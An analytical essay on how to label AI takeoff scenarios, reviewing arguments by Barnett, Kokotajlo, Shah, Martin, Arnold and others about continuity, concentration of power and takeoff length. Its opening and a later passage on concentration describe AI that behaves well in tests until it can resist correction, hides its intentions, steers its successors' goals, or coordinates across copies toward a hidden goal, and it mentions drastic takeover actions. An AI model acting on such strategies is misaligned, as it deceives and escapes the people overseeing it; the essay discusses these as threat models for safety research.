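Barnett cared about continuity mainly because small steps might let developers catch a dangerous AI and correct the next one. His 2019 essay considered an AI that behaves well in tests while it is weak, because its developers could still change it, and turns on them once they can't. In a continuous takeoff, he expected some such AI to try too early and fail. He thought the damage would be more like a bad product launch, such as that of Microsoft's unpopular Windows Vista, than world domination.

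One reader objected that an AI too weak to win has no reason to rebel. It could cooperate, quietly influence the design of its successors so that they share its goals, and leave the rebellion to them. Barnett replied that failed attempts would come before the first successful one, and that he would count an AI that could hide its intentions indefinitely as having already succeeded. He thereby concedes much of the objection, because developers get failures to learn from only if AIs misjudge their chances or can't conceal what they want, and small steps guarantee neither.

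Another reader described a danger that remains even if everybody knows the AIs have the wrong goals. AIs that can't take over would still mostly follow instructions, so companies could earn enormous sums from them. A company that deployed more of them would keep all the extra revenue while adding only slightly to the world's risk. At some point the AIs' combined power would pass a level nobody could predict, and humans would abruptly lose control. Each step would be small and people would have plenty of warning, but each company would still have a reason to continue.

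A warning may also be of little use to people who can't repair the fault. One commenter quoted Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, who compared small early mistakes in AI design to an early-1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text. Decades later, that decision was still a major source of security holes. The commenter expected even a careful project with a lead of several years to keep failing its own safety tests without understanding why. The project might then lose its lead, ignore some of the tests, or keep patching the system until it passed because of a loophole in the tests.

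A more hopeful reader answered that a reliable test would be much more useful during training than after it, because developers could go back to the point where the AI started to go wrong. That seems right, but nobody in the exchange claimed to have such a test. Another reader asked Barnett to name a failure that would become easy to fix once developers could reproduce it, and doubted that any current research dealt with such failures.

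Part of Barnett's case still holds despite these objections. A series of slightly better systems at least gives developers something to examine, whereas a single huge jump doesn't. But developers also need enough time to examine those systems, and people have disagreed about how much that time matters.

Sammy Martin, whose 2020 LessWrong essay defended the distinction, thought that elapsed time matters more than whether progress is continuous. He still considered jumps important because they shorten a takeoff and make plans fail if those plans rely on weaker AIs to supervise a slightly stronger one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed, arguing that whether jumps occur determines which lines of safety research can work, while elapsed time has very little influence on that. He allowed that time might matter more for policy, but guessed that even there the choice of institutions would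 depend heavily on whether to expect jumps.

Suppose a method of supervision works as long as the stronger AI is at most twice as capable as its supervisor. A thousandfold rise in capability is about ten doublings, so developers can apply the method ten times, whether the rise takes ten years or ten weeks. But the method fails if capability jumps tenfold at once, however long they had to prepare. So Shah's view is strongest if AIs do all the checking. Martin's is strongest if people have to do part of it, because if they need a month to examine each new system, the method also fails in the ten-week takeoff, where each doubling takes only a week.

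### Does one project pull ahead?

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain such an advantage even in a continuous takeoff, where competitors might be expected to stay close behind and power to be spread widely. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead to take over the world, whether or not it tries. Kokotajlo assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance that one project would gain this advantage at 30 per cent or more.

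Kokotajlo argued partly from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships soon did the same to them. He was fairly confident that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. No state ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries. But if everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, he reasoned, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough to conquer the world.

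Hanson had doubted that one project could out-invent everyone else, but in Kokotajlo's model a project can lead without doing so. Every project can use all published discoveries, and each decides which of its own to publish. The project with the most unpublished discoveries is therefore ahead of each of the others, even if together they discover far more. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology secret because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out, but Kokotajlo thought a single company would leak much less than an entire economy. He also noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

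Kokotajlo later decided a key step was wrong, and explained the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has hoarded 30 discoveries and its rival gains 10 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If research everywhere speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 100 a year and can match those 30 discoveries in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a hoard of 300.

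In the original argument, the required lead shrank from 30 years to three while the actual lead stayed at three. Measured in discoveries, the required lead stays at 300, because 30 years at the old pace and three years at the new pace both produce that many. A reader suggested that the power to take over might depend on the lead in discoveries, and Kokotajlo replied that this might be a better model. On these figures, the leader still needs a lead ten times as large as the one it has.

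A leading project can keep its lead, measured in time, if its own secrets drive most of its acceleration. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. They stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, although the distance between them grows. But if 90 per cent of their acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. In the same way, a project that gets most of its ideas from public research will lose its time lead as that research speeds up.

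He therefore concluded that the more widely a takeoff spreads, the harder it is for one project to dominate. He still thought a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff that lasted several years. Christiano found such an advantage plausible for a major nation but not for a company. Kokotajlo answered that a company needn't defeat the United States in a war, because it might gain control of the government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism.

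The corrected argument is still a reason not to use "continuous" to mean that nobody will dominate. The 30 per cent figure is a guess, but the share of research that a leader does in secret can be large or small whatever the shape of the overall progress curve.

### Labels for where the growth happens

One commenter proposed "external" and "internal", or "economic" and "unilateral", to distinguish AI that advances through a wide economy from AI that advances through its own closed work. Another participant, assuming that this was the important distinction, preferred "integrated" and "isolated". "Integrated" and "isolated" don't suggest any particular number of projects, and they leave open whether the connection to the rest of the world is through markets, governments or shared research.

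The commenter also complained that "soft" wrongly suggests people would be able to keep up. Another participant had always assumed "soft takeoff" meant that, and had cited Stephan Bugaj and Ben Goertzel for it in 2012. In their definition, AI becomes far more powerful than humans in a soft takeoff, but slowly enough for people to keep interacting with it as this happens. They called a takeoff hard if it took months or less.

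Bugaj and Goertzel's definition is close to coupling, and it is useful to anyone who hopes to correct AIs as they develop. By this definition, a takeoff that overwhelms everyone isn't soft, even if its curve is smooth. But Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, uses "soft" for a takeoff in which many sectors of society adapt together to incremental advances, and contrasts it with a harder one in which a single project "goes foom". So "soft" could refer to human participation, small steps or the number of projects, and a reader would have to look up which one was meant.

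Another proposal, meant for the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, was "economic" and "atomic". In an economic takeoff, AI transforms the economy before any AI can take over. In an atomic takeoff, an AI takes some drastic physical action, such as releasing a supervirus or destroying every computer chip it doesn't control, before the abilities it used have had wide economic effects. The author thought both men expected such an action eventually. They disagreed about whether the economic transformation would come first, which Christiano thought probable and Yudkowsky thought only possible.

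This pair has the advantage of predicting the order of two events, one of which economists could watch for. But "atomic" makes most people think of nuclear weapons, and the author had to explain that it didn't necessarily mean tiny robots either.

### Labels for who has the power

Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI safety and governance, came to prefer a spectrum from "concentrated" takeoff, within one organisation in one country, to "distributed" takeoff, involving many organisations and countries. A commenter on Arnold's post gave several reasons for preferring the same pair. Many of the reasons people give for caring about fast and slow takeoff are about concentrated power. The pair also leads to more concrete questions, such as how one laboratory would outcompete the others. Concentrated power is also dangerous whether people misuse the AI or the AI has the wrong goals.

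Ngo's terms still don't specify what is concentrated. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, separated three things that can vary independently: who develops the best models, who runs them for customers, and who decides what they do. Three companies might develop all the leading models, license them to hundreds of firms that run them, and let billions of people give them tasks. People could correctly call this either concentrated or distributed, depending on which of the three they meant. Barnett thought that development was becoming concentrated, that services were probably consolidating, and that control was more widely spread.

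Barnett argued that the last kind of concentration matters most for one common fear, in which all powerful AIs act together as a single agent and seize power. He considered this much less plausible if many users can direct AIs towards different goals. His argument holds as long as the users are in control. If a billion people use copies of one model that has a hidden goal, their different instructions may not stop the copies from working together towards it. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, accordingly lists homogeneity (how similar AI systems are to one another) and polarity (how concentrated power is among them) as separate features of takeoff.

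### Four takeoffs to try the labels on

The main pairs work well on the cases that people had in mind when they proposed them. A fairer test includes some awkward ones:

| Takeoff | External or internal? | Economic or unilateral? | Integrated or isolated? | Distributed or concentrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven growth spreads across the whole economy | External | Economic | Integrated | Distributed |
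| One company runs a closed software loop | Internal | Unilateral | Isolated | Concentrated |
| Several companies each run such a loop | Internal | Neither | Isolated from the economy | Somewhere between |
| One state project absorbs vast outside resources | External | Unilateral, and partly economic | Integrated for its supplies | Concentrated |

The first two rows show why "economic" and "unilateral" look like opposites. In the third row, AI does almost all the work inside each company, so the takeoff is internal, but it isn't unilateral because several companies are doing it. In the fourth, the takeoff is unilateral because one government is in charge, but it isn't internal because the project depends on chips, power stations and engineers from all over the country.

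"Economic" describes the channel through which growth happens, while "unilateral" describes the number of actors. A takeoff could therefore be both or neither, just as a journey can be both by train and alone, or neither. The opposite of "unilateral" is "multilateral", and the closest opposite of "economic" here is probably "internal".

The difference between one closed loop and several matters for policy. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* explains that competing projects have a reason to develop new capabilities before their rivals, which may lead them to neglect safety. Merging the Western projects would end the competition between them, though teams inside the merged project might still race one another. The merger would also change the situation from something like the third row of the table to something like the fourth.

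Kokotajlo has since written a policy roadmap called *AI 2040* with several co-authors. As he discussed with Lawfare, it describes a scenario in which the United States and China become very open about their AI research to prevent a race. Such openness addresses rivalry between projects, but an official who had heard only that the takeoff was "internal" wouldn't know whether there was any.

"External" and "internal" do better on the test, partly because each row has a clear answer. They also help an inspector decide where to look, since economic statistics would show much of an external takeoff, while seeing much of an internal one would require access to the company. Their weakness, as the commenter admitted, is that most cases may lie in between. The AI's share of the research is a rough measure of where a takeoff lies, but it leaves out chips and money. A company whose AI did 95 per cent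 of the research might still need twice as many chips every year.

We can't tell from any of the four descriptions whether progress would be smooth or sharp, or how long it would take. Economic growth can speed up abruptly, and a closed software loop can make slow progress for years. The descriptions also mostly leave open whether the economy would be transformed before an attempted takeover, since a company with a closed loop might sell its best models or keep them secret.

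### "Smooth", "gradual" and other words for the shape

Arnold's own favourites were "smooth" and "sharp". One commenter said that "smooth" or "gradual" and "sharp" or "abrupt" were leading his poll at that point. But the commenter complained that people had begun to associate smoothness with the steady gains that AI companies get from larger models, and to treat those gains as support for Christiano's view.

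The commenter thought they might support the opposite view. A company can improve its models faster than customers learn to use them. OpenAI's then-new o1 model seemed to have doctorate-level ability in many fields, yet the commenter expected a better model to make it obsolete before it could replace much human work. If that continued, capability could rise smoothly for years with little economic effect, until an AI was able to take over.

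*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, an essay written for a student competition, uses another pair of labels. It places "gradualists" such as Christiano at one end of a spectrum and "catastrophists" such as Yudkowsky, who expect a sudden transition around human level, at the other. These labels are convenient for sorting people but describe takeoffs poorly, because a gradual takeoff can end in catastrophe and an abrupt one might in principle go well.

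Smoothness also differs from predictability. One participant pointed out that AI could improve through many small innovations without following a trend anyone could extrapolate, because innovations might come quickly one year and slowly the next. "On trend" is probably the best synonym for "continuous" in Barnett's sense, and at two syllables it also addresses Arnold's worry that people won't put up with longer words.

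### Arnold's reply

Arnold found "external" and "internal" interesting but "a bit too opinionated about the mechanism involved". He wasn't confident that those mechanisms would be decisive. He also doubted that the mechanism made much difference to what a term implied for strategy.

He is right if only the number of months matters, because six months of warning is the same amount of time whether AI advances through a thousand companies or in one data centre. But a label that leaves out the mechanism hides a difference that matters a great deal to a government that wants to slow the process down. The government could restrict one company's loop by restricting that company, whereas growth across the whole economy would give it no such target.

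Arnold's preferred terms aren't completely neutral either. He expected smooth takeoffs to tend to be quicker because he assumed people would use AI to build AI from early on, which is also a view about mechanism. Someone can say "smooth" without holding that view, just as someone can use "internal" to name the possibility of a closed loop without believing it will happen.

Arnold's stronger point was that people should avoid terms with misleading connotations but shouldn't try too hard to control what a term implies politically. He said he had objected to "fast" and "slow" because they were actively misleading. There is no clear line between making a word clearer and using it to manipulate people, and those who disagree with you can't easily tell which you are doing. If everyone promotes the words that suit their own agenda, everyone has to keep promoting harder just to keep the influence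 they had.

"Economic" and "unilateral" are open to this objection. "Economic" sounds like ordinary prosperity, although people could also lose control during a worldwide boom. "Unilateral" sounds like aggression, although one project might be ahead simply because the others had failed. These words would appeal to people who already feared closed AI projects but not to people who ran them.

But Arnold's reply doesn't answer the complaint that led to the proposal. The commenter objected to "smooth" and "gradual" because they would give listeners a false belief, not because of their tone. Arnold objected to "slow" for the same reason. If that is a good reason to drop "slow", it is also a good reason to be careful with "smooth".

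Arnold suggested "rolling" for the smooth case because its connotation felt right to him, but he then reported that somebody had found it unintuitive.

### Is one word enough?

The most general objection to all these pairs is that a choice between two words gives one bit of information, far too little to describe a takeoff. The participant who raised it pointed out that some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years, and others if it lasts more than six months. Some people also say takeoff begins when AI doubles the speed of AI research, while others say it begins when AI makes research ten times as fast.

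Another participant accepted the words as a scale, on which one takeoff can be slower or smoother than another. A scale covers cases in between, but a single scale can't show that a takeoff is smooth, quick and concentrated all at once. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a wiki page about the same debate, suggests describing the world before takeoff separately from the speed of takeoff. Its author suspected that Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed about the speed and disagreed mostly about what would come before. Calling one view "soft" and the other "hard" would hide that agreement.

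How much information a single label loses depends on whether the properties tend to occur together. One commenter on Arnold's post listed six, including how long takeoff lasts, how jumpy progress is, how predictable it is, and whether AI improves hardware or only software. Six yes-or-no properties allow 64 combinations, which one word can only divide into two groups. But the commenter also thought the properties were closely related. If short takeoffs were nearly always jumpy, unpredictable and confined to software, readers could infer those other properties from the word "short".

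The evidence so far doesn't support relying on that. Kokotajlo's example combines smooth overall progress with one dominant project, and several closed loops combine internal research with competition. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so we don't know how rare such combinations are.

Several people therefore preferred numbers. One suggested naming the unit, as in a "days-long" or "years-long" takeoff. Another summed up their own expectations from mid-2024 as 1.5/1/0.5 years, a researcher friend's as 4/2/0.1, and those of some other acquaintances as 20/80/never. Two people who both say "slow" would seem to agree much more closely than this. But readers can't interpret the figures without knowing which three periods they measure.

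Even a plain length is ambiguous unless the speaker gives both ends. The loop with 5 per cent steps and no minimum generation time illustrates this. Suppose that everyone agrees takeoff ends when the AI is a thousand times as capable as it was at the beginning of the example:

| When the clock starts | Length of the takeoff |
|---|---|
| At the original capability | about 210 days |
| At 10 times the original capability | about 21 days |
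| At 100 times the original capability | about 2 days |

Three people could watch the same self-improvement loop and say that takeoff lasted months, weeks or days, even if they disagreed only about when it began.

Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast avoids this problem. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected it to become clearly superhuman within another year.

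Governments can use Davidson's forecast to plan, and later evidence can prove it wrong. But it may be hard to agree on what share of jobs an AI can do, especially if few employers have tried it. And because the forecast is a length of time, it can't specify whether one company or fifty would own the AI, or how large the steps between models would be.

A description good enough for planning will therefore take a sentence. Short labels are still useful in conversation, and one participant in Arnold's discussion recalled a LessWrong saying that you get about five words to convey an idea to a large audience. It is then better to choose words that suit the decision at hand. Someone worried about a lack of time can say "a two-year takeoff" and add the start and end points when asked. Someone worried about domination can say "unilateral", provided they mean one project as opposed to several. "Internal"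 is a reasonable word for a loop in which AI does nearly all the research.

With these words, the state project in the table could be described as "an external, unilateral takeoff that lasts two years, from AI that doubles the speed of research to AI that could defeat every government". If several companies run closed loops over the same period, their takeoff is internal and multilateral. An official who read both descriptions would know that the two cases allow equally little time, but only the second calls for an agreement between rivals.
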